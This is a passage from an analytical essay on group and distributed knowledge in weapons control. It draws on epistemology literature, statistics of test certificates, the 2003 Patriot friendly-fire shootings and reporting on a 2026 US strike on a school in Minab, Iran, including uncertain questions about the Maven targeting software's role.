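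Lindqvist, Velázquez-Quesada and Ågotnes (2024), in *Variations on distributed belief*, avoid this by looking at the largest subgroups whose members' beliefs are consistent. Here the analyst and operator form one such subgroup with the tester and another with the commander. "Cautious" distributed belief keeps only what follows in both subgroups, so it includes the trucks and the dust but leaves the error rate open. "Bold" distributed belief accepts whatever follows in either, so it includes the claim that the launch is dangerous and, separately, the claim that it is safe. The cautious version is the better guide to a launch because the staff can see from it what to check.

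Another approach is to weight the beliefs. In Lorini and Rozplokhas's *Graded Distributed Belief* (2025), a group's strength of belief in a statement is the sum of its members' strengths, and its disagreement is the smallest total weight that one must remove to make its beliefs consistent. If the tester's belief in the high error rate has a weight of 5 and the commander's contrary belief has a weight of 2, the disagreement is 2, and the commander's belief is the one to drop. But if two staff officers share the commander's belief, also at a weight of 2 each, the contrary belief totals 6, and removing the least weight now means discarding the only measurement anyone has made. Lorini and Rozplokhas state that their sum assumes independent members. That assumption fails here because the commander and the staff officers all got their belief from the same certificate, so the sum counts the same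 evidence three times.

*Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* (2024) defines distributed belief in a way that suits this case better. The definition merges only what members have observed, and infers the present value of each thing from the group's last observation of it. It would therefore include the dust trials but not the commander's assumption. Its weakness is that an old observation stands until somebody looks again, so if the group saw an empty road at dawn and nobody checked it again, the group would still believe it was empty at noon.

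### A password in four parts

A group can sometimes use an answer without any member learning it. Suppose four guards each know one digit of a vault's four-digit code and its position. Together, their digits determine the code, but each guard alone would still have 1,000 possible codes to choose from. The guards could tell one another their digits, but they can also open the vault without anyone learning the whole code if each enters a digit in turn and shields the keypad from the others.

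This adds a way for the separate parts to produce an action, which distributed knowledge lacks. Habgood-Coote's "Fragmented Knowledge" account, in *Group Knowledge, Questions, and the Division of Epistemic Labour*, requires it. On this account, a group can know the answer to a question because its members know parts of it, provided that the whole answer is available for the group to act on. The guards meet this condition. If one of them were locked in another building, they would still have distributed knowledge of the code but would fail the condition, as the grain-truck army does.

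A guard's digit for the keypad is right whatever the other digits are, but in the truck case, what the analyst, the tester and the operator should each do depends on what the others know. Twenty-five trucks are a much smaller worry on a clear day, and dust is no worry on an empty road. If each of the three could veto the launch based on their own fact alone, the army would launch only in situation 8. It would avoid the one dangerous situation but also give up six of the seven in which several errors were not to be expected. To do better, a person or software has to combine the facts before the launch.

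### Knowing whom to ask

To combine facts held by different people, a group needs some idea of who knows what. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called a group's shared system for storing and retrieving information a transactive memory. *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Raymond and Erber, 1991) gives the example of a person who does not know where the candles are but can find them in a blackout by asking their partner. Each partner has a kind of directory of what the other knows. People start with stereotypes and improve the directory by agreeing who will be responsible for what, learning each other's strengths, and noticing who heard a piece of news first or most recently.

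Wegner and colleagues tested the idea on 59 dating couples, keeping some people with their partners and pairing others with strangers. Each pair studied 64 sentences on seven subjects, such as food and history, without talking. In some pairs, the researchers told each person which subjects to remember. They then tested everyone separately and counted an item if either member of the pair recalled it. Without assigned subjects, couples remembered an average of 31.4 items and strangers 27.6. With assigned subjects, strangers averaged 30.1 and couples 23.8, apparently because the assignment interfered with a division of labor the couples already had.

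The couples' advantage when left to themselves is small, and the researchers admit that it is not very robust. The experiment also measured only how pairs divide up the memorizing, because partners could not ask each other questions. The result is still a useful warning to an army that expects a staff to work better as soon as it is reorganized on paper. Wegner and colleagues also describe a lapse that can follow such a change, when each partner neglects to remember something because they expect the other to do it. The same gap would arise if a tester assumed that the training staff would warn operators about dust, while the training staff assumed that the certificate covered it.

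Lewis and Herndon (2011) review later research and find compelling evidence that such systems affect how well groups perform. They also discuss the need for frameworks suited to complex tasks with many activities, and an attack is a task of this kind.

A directory that listed people only by subject would not have saved the grain trucks, because the commander had no reason to ask about dust. A useful entry would start from the launch conditions: "If it is dusty, call the tester before using this weapon near traffic." The commander did not know that dust mattered, so the tester would have had to write this entry, and could have done so without knowing where or when anyone would launch.

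## Relying on experts without understanding their work

Suppose the grain-truck commander had such a directory, heard from the operator that it was dusty, and called the tester, who advised against launching near traffic. The commander has never read a trial report and could not judge one. If the commander now knows that the launch is dangerous, then one person can meet the knowledge condition by trusting others, and there is no need to decide whether the army itself has knowledge.

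### Knowing something because an expert knows it

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that a layperson can rationally believe a claim because they have good reasons to think an expert has good reasons to believe it. This holds even if the layperson has not done the research, could not do it, or does not understand the expert's evidence. Hardwig reasons that if such beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more, since nobody can check more than a little of what it knows. He also argues that people who insisted on thinking everything through for themselves would end up with cruder beliefs.

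B's reasons for believing the claim show only that A, the expert, is worth listening to. They are not evidence for the claim itself, so the case for it is no stronger after B hears of it. A chain of trust therefore has to end with somebody who has the evidence.

Much of science works this way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how the team had arrived at a given number in it. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the analysts then measured 300,000 events to find the 47 they wanted. Hardwig reduces such work to a chain of five people, which we can adapt to the grain trucks:

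1. A, the tester, knows the classifier's error rate in dust.
2. B, the analyst, knows that 25 trucks will use the road.
3. C, the operator, learns the rate from A, sees the dust, and concludes that the rate applies today.
4. D, a planner, hears from B and C, multiplies, and expects three false identifications.
5. E, the commander, hears this from D.

Hardwig gives two possible answers to whether E knows the claim. One is that a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it. The other is that only the community of all five knows it, so E may say "we know" but not "I know". Hardwig suggests that the second answer may be easier to accept, because it keeps the old idea that a knower must understand a claim and have the evidence for it.

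This choice matters less for the control of weapons than for the theory of knowledge. Whichever answer is right, D has combined the facts and E has heard the result. Even a commander who is entitled to say only "we know" has a rational belief about the danger and can hold fire. The original grain-truck army has nobody in the role of C or D, so a government could not use Hardwig's argument to claim that the army had knowledge.

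One can also credit both a research team and individuals with knowledge, because a reader can learn a result from a team much as from a single expert.

### Trusting a whole organization

*Toward a Truly Social Epistemology*, by Shieber, treats individuals as the knowers but holds that an organization can supply the grounds for their beliefs. Its example is an eighteen-volume set of mathematical tables that Gaspard de Prony organized for the French government in the Napoleonic era. One group of workers chose the formulas, seven or eight people who knew mathematics well turned these into numbers, and sixty to eighty others did the sums. Nine-tenths of this last group could only add and subtract, and they usually made fewer mistakes than those who knew more mathematics.

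On Shieber's account, someone who looks up a logarithm in these tables knows its value if the value is correct, they believe it, and the process that led to the belief reliably produces true beliefs. That process can include other people and their instruments. Many philosophers also require the user to have some ability to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. Shieber thinks this requirement is too strong, since even the members of an organization that produces such tables often cannot tell what makes it reliable.

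A classifier's error rate, unlike a logarithm, changes with the weather. Suppose the army's certificates are reliable for clear days but not for dusty ones. By Shieber's standard, a commander who trusts the certificate on a clear day knows that the weapon is fit to use, but the same commander will trust it just as firmly on a dusty day and be wrong. Shieber's standard may correctly identify who knows what, but a commander who would launch on both days was merely lucky that the weapon was fit to use on the clear one.

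Shieber accepts that people need positive reasons to trust in some settings. A tourist in a souq would be foolish to believe a shopkeeper who said the first price was the best. Buying a weapon is probably more like shopping in a souq than looking up a logarithm, because the manufacturer knows more about the product than the army does and wants to sell it. Hardwig also allows laypeople to reject an expert's word if they suspect bias, lying or a wish to protect colleagues. Such suspicions matter more for a layperson than for a fellow expert, who can test the argument itself. A commander who cannot interpret trial data can still ask who ran the trials and who paid for them.

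### Facts are easier to pass on than understanding

Hardwig imagines a listener who hears from an eminent physicist that a quark is a fundamental particle, without knowing what either term means. Checking the physicist's credentials gives the listener a reason to accept the sentence but doesn't help them use it. The tester's advice is much more useful because the commander can act on it.

A commander can trust an engineer's warning about errors in dust without understanding what causes them. If there is smoke instead, the commander has no rule to follow, though the engineer could predict the same errors. The engineer could teach the commander the cause, but learning it takes more time and effort than accepting a warning.

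The philosopher Kate Devitt's comparison of two archers bears on how much understanding control requires. The expert senses the changing wind and shoots during a lull, while the novice wants to hit the target but cannot judge the conditions. A novice with a good coach might hit the target by shooting when told to, but would not know when to shoot if the coach went home.

Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, holds that meaningful human control requires operators to know that a weapon is reliable and suits its setting. One of Devitt's cases shows how trust can be misplaced without anyone noticing. A soldier in a tank is about to fire on a building when a normally reliable data feed shows civilians in front of it. An enemy has faked the feed, but civilians happen to be there, so the soldier's belief is true only by luck.

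Devitt also describes a drone that normally identifies targets using its own software, a human operator, and separate intelligence. If it loses communications, only the software is left, which may not be enough to justify an attack, and the drone may have to withdraw. Someone can apply this rule without knowing how the software recognizes targets, but they need to know which sources their confidence depends on and be able to tell when those sources are lost.

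This seems a reasonable minimum for a commander too. The commander can leave the workings of the classifier to the engineer, who may meet the tracing condition's requirement for a person in a position to understand. But the commander has to know that the certificate depends on visibility, or have a colleague who will say so in time.

Commanders can learn some of this through practice. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes "advance control directives", modeled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. Before authorizing a weapon's future actions, commanders would work with it in exercises, trials and simulations. Simulators would slow down very fast weapons so that people could follow each decision, and speed up very slow ones. Commanders would learn how the weapon behaves, but only in the conditions that someone had thought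 to simulate. If the simulator left out dust, for example, a commander might become more confident in the weapon without learning how dust affects it.

### What a test certificate tells its reader

Suppose the munition's certificate rests on 300 clear-weather trials in which the classifier never took a truck for a radar. It would be a mistake to conclude that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 trials without an error is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the rate at which this chance is 5 percent, we solve:

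- (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05
- p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or just under 1 percent.

Statisticians say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent, the tester's figure for clear weather, because any higher rate would have given a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. Lower rates are all compatible with the record, though some make it much more likely than others.

| True error rate | Chance of no errors in 300 trials |
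|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 74% |

A classifier that errs once in every 200 trials would thus, more than a fifth of the time, receive a certificate recording no errors. It takes almost 3,000 error-free trials to show with the same confidence that a classifier's error rate is below 0.1 percent.

The bound also covers only conditions like those in the trials. If 10 of the 300 trials had taken place in dust, again without an error, they would support only an upper bound of about 26 percent on the error rate in dust. At the true rate of 12 percent, 10 dust trials would all be free of errors about 28 percent of the time (0.88¹⁰). Similarly, if the army filmed the same 10 trucks 30 times each, it may have learned little more than it would have from 10 trials.

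An average error rate can also hide the danger. Combining the tester's 50 dust trials, which had 6 errors, with 300 error-free trials in good weather gives 6 errors in 350, or 1.7 percent. That figure is correct for all the trials together, but the error rate in dust was 12 percent, about seven times higher.

Someone has to compare the conditions of the trials, which the tester knows, with the conditions on the day of use, which the operator knows. The simplest method is to list the tested conditions on the certificate, with the number of trials in each, and have the operator check the list before launching. But testers can list only the conditions they thought to record, and every day differs from the trials in many ways, most of them harmless. Recognizing the differences that matter requires some understanding of why the classifier fails, which is a good reason to have an engineer write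 part of the list.

In 1991, a US Army Patriot missile defense battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that the battery's computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Technical specialists knew about the fault and had already written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that operators would run the computer long enough for the fault to matter without restarting it. The operators knew how long they ran it, and the battery failed because nobody correctly compared this with what the specialists assumed.

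Armies are now working out how to test AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) collects 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and adds a dozen interviews from July and August 2026. It counts a practice only if the document makes clear what the testers examine, at which stage, and against what criterion. A commander reading a certificate would need at least that information. Because the collection draws on published documents, it is better evidence of what testers are supposed to do than of what information reaches the people who use the weapons. The interviews also covered the monitoring and reapproval of systems in service, which matter because a software update can make an earlier test out of date.

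### What Patriot crews knew in 2003

Early on March 23, 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. About ten days later, another Patriot missile destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between the two shootings, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it, but no one was hurt. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, counts 11 Patriot engagements, two of which were shootings of allied aircraft. The other nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and at least eight of those succeeded.

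The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains how the first mistake happened. The Patriot computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its programmers had based the criteria for such missiles on types from all over the world, which made the criteria so broad that the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

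The battery then queried the aircraft's identification system, a device that answers a coded radio signal to show that an aircraft is friendly. The device did not reply, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit warning did not show. The aircrew had a procedure for flying without the device, but they could use it only if they knew about the fault. The battery had not loaded a simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, so it could not try that code instead. The battery's main communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters through a neighboring battery's radio.

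Some of the danger was known well before that night. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had shown the system sometimes misclassified what its radar was tracking. The developers did not fully correct this, and the information did not reach operator training or standard procedures. Hawley is less certain whether individual users were never told or were told with little effect. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, reports that the coded identification system had also performed poorly in many training exercises. According to *Machine Failing*, pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often.

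Hawley had warned in particular about automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorize each shot. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls writing a paper in 1992 on the dangers of automation in air defense and unsuccessfully urging system and training developers to be cautious. After the 2003 shootings, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

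According to the Ministry of Defence, Patriot crews were trained "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". They had practiced recognizing threats in general, but not the particular threats from Iraq or how to spot false alarms. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions in Patriot crews, whereas a navigation team's plotter has usually taken bearings before.

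The crews trusted the software. Hawley writes that people on the development side assumed the crews would make up for its known errors, and that no test ever checked this assumption. Hardwig says a chain of trust must end in evidence, but here each group relied on the other, and neither had evidence that a crew could catch a misclassified aircraft. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures when they fired on the Tornado.

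The danger depended on how many friendly aircraft were flying as well as how often the software erred, so telling the crews that it sometimes erred would not have been enough. The Defense Science Board counts about 41,000 coalition flights during the period in which Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. Suppose, hypothetically, that the system had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would have produced about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would have been false. At one flight in 1,000, it would have produced 41 false alarms, more than four-fifths of the total, even though it would have classified 99.9 percent of friendly flights correctly.

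Testers could have supplied the error rate, air planners the number of flights, and intelligence officers an estimate of the enemy missiles. As with the grain trucks, the warning comes from combining figures held by different people. The Board makes a similar point without choosing an error rate. It says that the 60 deployed Patriot units had possibly millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure could lead to a unit firing on one.

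The crew might have acted differently if they had known this, but they had little time to decide. The British inquiry estimated about one minute, and Hawley less than ten seconds. *Machine Failing* doubts that even experienced operators could have reduced the risk much, because they had so little time and information to overrule the system. But the inquiry found that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A simple warning that descending aircraft could briefly look like missiles might have been enough, and the crew could have used it without understanding the software. Holding fire would have been risky, though, since a real anti-radiation missile would have been coming straight at them.

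The second shooting is a better argument for understanding the system. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at a battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. In automatic mode, however, a ready launcher fires at whatever the system has classified as a ballistic missile. One battery fired, and its missile hit the F/A-18.

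Hawley thinks the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. A rule that "ready" meant "fire" would have prevented the mistake, but the standby arrangement was less than two weeks old, so crews had little time to learn such rules from experience. Someone had to work out in advance how the arrangement and the automatic mode would interact. This is why Hawley says operators often need deep knowledge of an automated system, including how its control software determines what it does.

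The Army later changed the training so that operators learn to question the system's classifications. In 2006 it tested new software meant to correct many of the faults, and crews again made mistakes like those of 2003. Hawley, who took part in the evaluation, found that the testers concentrated on hardware and software and tended to assess operators mostly with questionnaires. Operators who are new to a system's functions "don't know what they don't know", so their answers can leave out the most important problems. The request to release the software to Patriot units contained the usual assurances that all was well and mostly omitted the operator and training problems found in the test. Anyone relying on that request would have had less reason to be careful than the people who had watched the test.

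## The Minab school strike of February 2026

The United States struck a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab with a Tomahawk cruise missile. The missing knowledge was about the target, whereas the Patriot crews had lacked knowledge about their own weapon. Hardly anyone would call a Tomahawk autonomous, because it flies to coordinates that people have entered beforehand. People approved the target, and an American analyst had reportedly noticed years earlier that it was a school.

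### A school on part of a former naval base

Satellite images from 2013 show the school's building inside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. A wall has separated it from the base since 2015, and the school had its own entrances by early 2016, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. Google Earth shows an outdoor play area from 2017. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), Xinhua's summary of a CNN report, describes an image from December 2025 in which many people appear to be playing in the schoolyard. A Reuters investigation, reprinted in The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found that the school had also been online for years.

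The strike happened on Saturday, February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and teachers in Minab started calling parents to pick up their children, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The provincial governor said the strike occurred at about 10:45, while a teacher who survived said it occurred at about 11:16, in testimony collected by Airwars (2026), a London group that investigates civilian deaths. At least two missiles hit the school and a pharmacy next to it.

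Iranian state media soon reported 168 dead, and later press reports gave totals of 175 to 182. In April the Minab prosecutor revised the 168 down to 156, including a six-month-old fetus. Airwars has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and the Associated Press gives the group's upper estimate as 168. The Airwars minimum is probably the safest figure, because the group looks for independent sources for each name instead of accepting an official list unchecked.

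### What is official

The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

In March, officials told the New York Times that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible for the strike (republished in Oman Observer, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, 2026). The inquiry found that officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. An officer from outside the command reportedly submitted a full investigation in April. In May the command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, said publicly that the work was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Members of Congress were still demanding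 the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

The government has conceded much less publicly than these officials did in private. Airwars notes that by June the government had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a Guard base. President Trump said that month, "I don't think it was us", and in July he said that old intelligence might have been the cause. By contrast, when an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility in less than a month.

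Almost everything known about how the information moved comes from anonymous sources, some of whom may work for an agency that wants another agency to take the blame. Their accounts agree that the intelligence was outdated but differ on details, and the Pentagon's report could still prove parts of them wrong.

### The remark that never reached the target list

In June, Bloomberg reported that investigators had found a missed remark by an analyst who noticed changes at the site in 2019. The military had listed the site as a naval facility. The analyst flagged the changes in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official database from which the military develops its targets. Other people reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. The Los Angeles Times carried the Bloomberg story, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of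 targets* summarizes it.

A US official gave the Associated Press a similar account, saying that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but that word did not spread far enough among the various staffs and agencies to reach the people who developed targets. This lends the first account some support, though both news organizations may have spoken to the same person. The two versions also differ on what the analyst reported, which matters because the tool contained the decisive fact only if the analyst wrote that the site was now a school. If the analyst wrote only that it had changed, somebody still had to find out what it had become.

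The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. Each target in MIDB has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the agency responsible for the school was probably either Central Command's intelligence staff or the Defense Intelligence Agency. If the two offices were as unsure as that person, each could easily have left the job to the other, as the partners in Wegner's memory research sometimes did.

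Outdated imagery may explain less about the strike than people assume. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, when the wall, the entrances and the play area were already there. If so, the imagery showed a school, and whoever looked at it did not recognize it as one. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* is consistent with this explanation. Its sources said officials had failed to recognize subtle changes in satellite images and had missed public information about the school.

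### The warnings that commanders set aside

CNN reported a different failure in July. Its sources said senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, and had approved the strikes anyway. Two of the sources gave the reason as "expediency" (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

According to 袁's summary of the original report, both MIDB and MARS carried a clear notice that users had to update the Iranian entries before relying on them. In the last days before the war and for weeks afterwards, Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers to supply targets quickly. Analysts had time to update only the top tier, which consisted of missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that most directly threatened American forces. Many lower-tier entries, including the school's, stayed as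 they were, and some relied on information ten years old. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* quotes one source as saying that the military knew within days that the cause was "obviously old info".

Striking the launchers first made sense because a launcher can move or fire within the hour. That reason did not apply to the lower-tier targets struck the same day. A building beside a naval base cannot move, so the commanders could have postponed those strikes until somebody had checked the entries. No source has publicly explained why they did not.

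Target vetting, a check of the intelligence behind a target, was one more chance to catch the mistake. A commander, usually of three-star rank, has to approve every target, but vetting is optional. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether anyone ordered the vetting.

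### Staff cuts and Maven

In September, Bloomberg published a longer investigation that cited officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review. The officials named four contributing causes: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on artificial intelligence. This list comes from a summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), whose headline gives AI as the only cause. Another summary, *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), identifies the AI system as Maven.

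Wes Bryant worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had ordered in 2022. He told the Associated Press that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's staff cuts there stopped the office's work on updating no-strike lists, which record protected places such as schools and hospitals. People at the Pentagon already knew that the list was out of date. Bryant's account concerns the list in general and does not establish that a full staff would have added this school in time.

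Maven's role is much less certain. Maven is Palantir's planning platform, and the American version ran partly on Anthropic's Claude. According to The Washington Post, it suggested targets for the campaign, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Nobody has shown publicly that the school was one of them. A former senior defense official warned the Post against assuming that it was, because the United States had drawn up target lists for a war with Iran over decades and the building was probably already on one. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

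Overreliance on Maven could have contributed to the strike even if Maven did not propose the school. If planners expected the software to catch bad entries, they may have checked fewer of them, much as the Patriot's developers and crews each relied on the other. Software that draws on an entry wrongly labeled "naval facility" will also pass the mistake on faster than a clerk would. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on Maven, told the Post that the biggest challenge had always been supplying such models with current and accurate data.

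Admiral Cooper said in March that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. As far as anyone has reported, humans made that decision at Minab.

### Did the United States military know?

The analyst's remark raises the question of whether the military knew that the building was a school, and the bypassed warnings raise the separate question of whether it knew that its information about the building was too old to use. The accounts of group knowledge give different answers to the first question but the same answer to the second.

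| Account | Did it know the building was a school? | Did it know its information was too old? |
|---|---|---|
| Summative, counting operative members | No | Yes, if the commanders believed the warnings |
| Bird as Lackey defines the view | Yes, if target developers could have looked up the remark | Yes |
| Bird, requiring a possible role in decisions | No | Yes |
| Lackey | No | Yes, if the commanders believed the warnings |
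| Logic of pooled information | Yes, if the analyst still served and remembered | Yes |

These answers assume that the unnamed sources are right and that the remark identified the building as a school.

The remark supports Bird's view better than the grain-truck example did. Nobody in the grain-truck army had worked out that three errors were likely, but here a person had reached the relevant conclusion and recorded it, as the forgotten Dr. N. did. If a target developer could have opened the tool and searched for the site, the information was accessible to someone who needed it. The published reports don't show whether developers could do this.

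But that version of Bird's view seems to imply that the military knowingly bombed a school. Hardly anyone who accepts the story of the lost remark would describe the strike that way, because the phrase suggests a decision to kill children, and the remark had no influence on any decision. Bird's stricter requirement that knowledge be able to play a role in decisions avoids this result, because the tool had no link to the target list. Hiller and Randall would add that the military should have known the building was a school, since it kept a target database to collect such facts.

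On Lackey's account, the military did not know that the building was a school, because no operative member believed it. The remark still counts against the military, because the belief that the building was a naval facility would have failed Lackey's test of full disclosure. The commanders would have dropped that belief after five minutes with the analyst. Even without the analyst, the belief was unjustified, because the warnings had already given them reason not to trust the entry.

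In the logic of pooled information, a group has distributed knowledge of a fact if even one member knows it, so the conclusion about the military depends on whether the analyst was still a member. If the analyst had retired by 2026, no member knew about the school and the military had no distributed knowledge of it, although the remark was still in the tool.

One can avoid this by treating the two databases as the members, but then they contradict each other, since one lists a naval facility and the other a school. The cautious rule of Lindqvist and colleagues would then leave open what the building was. The group would not know that it was a school, but the uncertainty would have been enough to make a planner check again. A rule that gives priority to the latest observation would have produced the right answer here, because the analyst's remark was newer than the entry.

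The warnings are much simpler to assess, because they reached people with the authority to act, and citing "expediency" as the reason for ignoring them implies that those people had understood them. A commander who clicks through the same notice on every entry might stop taking it in, so the table makes two of the verdicts conditional. Unless that happened, the military knew, on every account, that it did not know what many of its targets were now used for.

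A commander with this kind of knowledge knows something about the whole list but little about any one building. Suppose that one in 500 of the old entries had become a civilian site, and that the military struck 1,000 such targets. The expected number of civilian sites hit would be 1,000 × 0.002 = 2. If the changes were independent, the chance of hitting at least one would be 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 percent. The commander could then foresee that the campaign would probably hit a civilian site such as a school, but not which strike would hit it. Roff and Moyes's insistence on judging each attack separately is useful here, because the people approving each of the 1,000 strikes would have had to consider what that building was now.

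The strike also fails Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition in two ways. The analyst's discovery had no effect on the launch because it never reached the commanders. The warnings did reach them, but they would have approved the same targets on the same day had the entries been fresh and free of warnings. The second failure is the more serious problem for anyone who wants to base control on the organization's knowledge, because here the people who needed the knowledge had it.

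### What better links would have fixed

If the reports are accurate, a link between the analyst's tool and the target database would probably have saved the school by showing a specific objection to whoever prepared the target. A warning that an analyst had identified the target as a school is much harder to ignore than a notice that thousands of entries are old.

Some targeting experts want to go further and have software compare the target list with public services such as Google Maps, flagging anomalies for people to review. In the Minab case, public sources contained plenty that such software could have flagged. The comparison would also save labor. If checking one target by hand takes two hours, checking 1,000 takes 2,000 hours, or a 40-hour week for 50 analysts. If software flagged 100 of the 1,000, the same analysts could check those in half a day. But the saving is useful only if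 the 100 include the sites that have changed, and the software might miss a village school with no website and no label on the map. An enemy would also soon learn what the software looked for, and could put false labels on real bases.

The link must also join records that describe the same thing. If one database lists a whole compound under a single number and another describes one building in its corner, a match on the compound's number may miss the building or label the entire compound a school. The reports do not show how the Minab site was listed. One of the Post's sources said the building had been identified as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot nearby, so even people familiar with the strike were unsure what the military thought it was hitting.

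Database links would not have addressed the fact that people reviewed the building and left its entry unchanged. Shanahan described targeting as a neglected career that had declined over two decades of counterterrorism, and said that by 2017 it was hard to find anyone to fill the posts. A connected database would therefore send more flags to the same few analysts.

A link would not have stopped commanders from bypassing a warning either. By CNN's account, the connection between the databases and the commanders worked, and the commanders went ahead. A stricter procedure might have helped. The database could withhold coordinates for any entry past a certain age until a named commander released that specific target and gave a reason. Commanders in a hurry could still give the same reason for 1,000 targets, but they would have to release each one separately under their own names, and the effort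 might persuade some of them to leave lower-tier targets for later.

The military may have made the same mistake again after the strike. Investigators interviewed the service members involved, and Cohen's sources said the findings could have helped commanders who were still bombing Iran avoid another such error. But Central Command restricted the interviews to a handful of officers. As of early July, nobody had ordered the deeper intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. This is reasonable if the aim is to keep the inquiry away from the agencies under suspicion, but it meant that officers kept choosing targets without the lessons of the first day.

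## Whether software can do the knowing

Software that compared the target list with public maps might have flagged the Minab school, and planning software might have stopped the launch near the grain trucks. In either case, a program would have combined facts that no person had put together. One could say that the program knew the result, that the organization knew it, or that nobody knew it until a person read the screen.

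### Giere: machines share the thinking, but only people know

The philosopher Ronald Giere held that only people know scientific results, even when machines do much of the work of reaching them. *Computation and Agency in Scientific Cognition* (Giere, 2003) treats the Hubble Space Telescope, its computers and its staff as one cognitive system. Detectors, computers and relay satellites each alter the signal a little before an astronomer sees an image, and no group of astronomers could make the image without them. But Giere saw no need to add that the system as a whole knows anything.

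Part of the reason is that "know" and "believe" are everyday words for what creatures with minds do. "Cognition" is a technical term, and Giere thought researchers could extend it as far as it helped them explain things. A person with a desktop computer can multiply two ten-digit numbers much faster than a person alone, so the pair performs a cognitive task. But it would be odd to say that the pair forgot the answer or regretted forgetting it.

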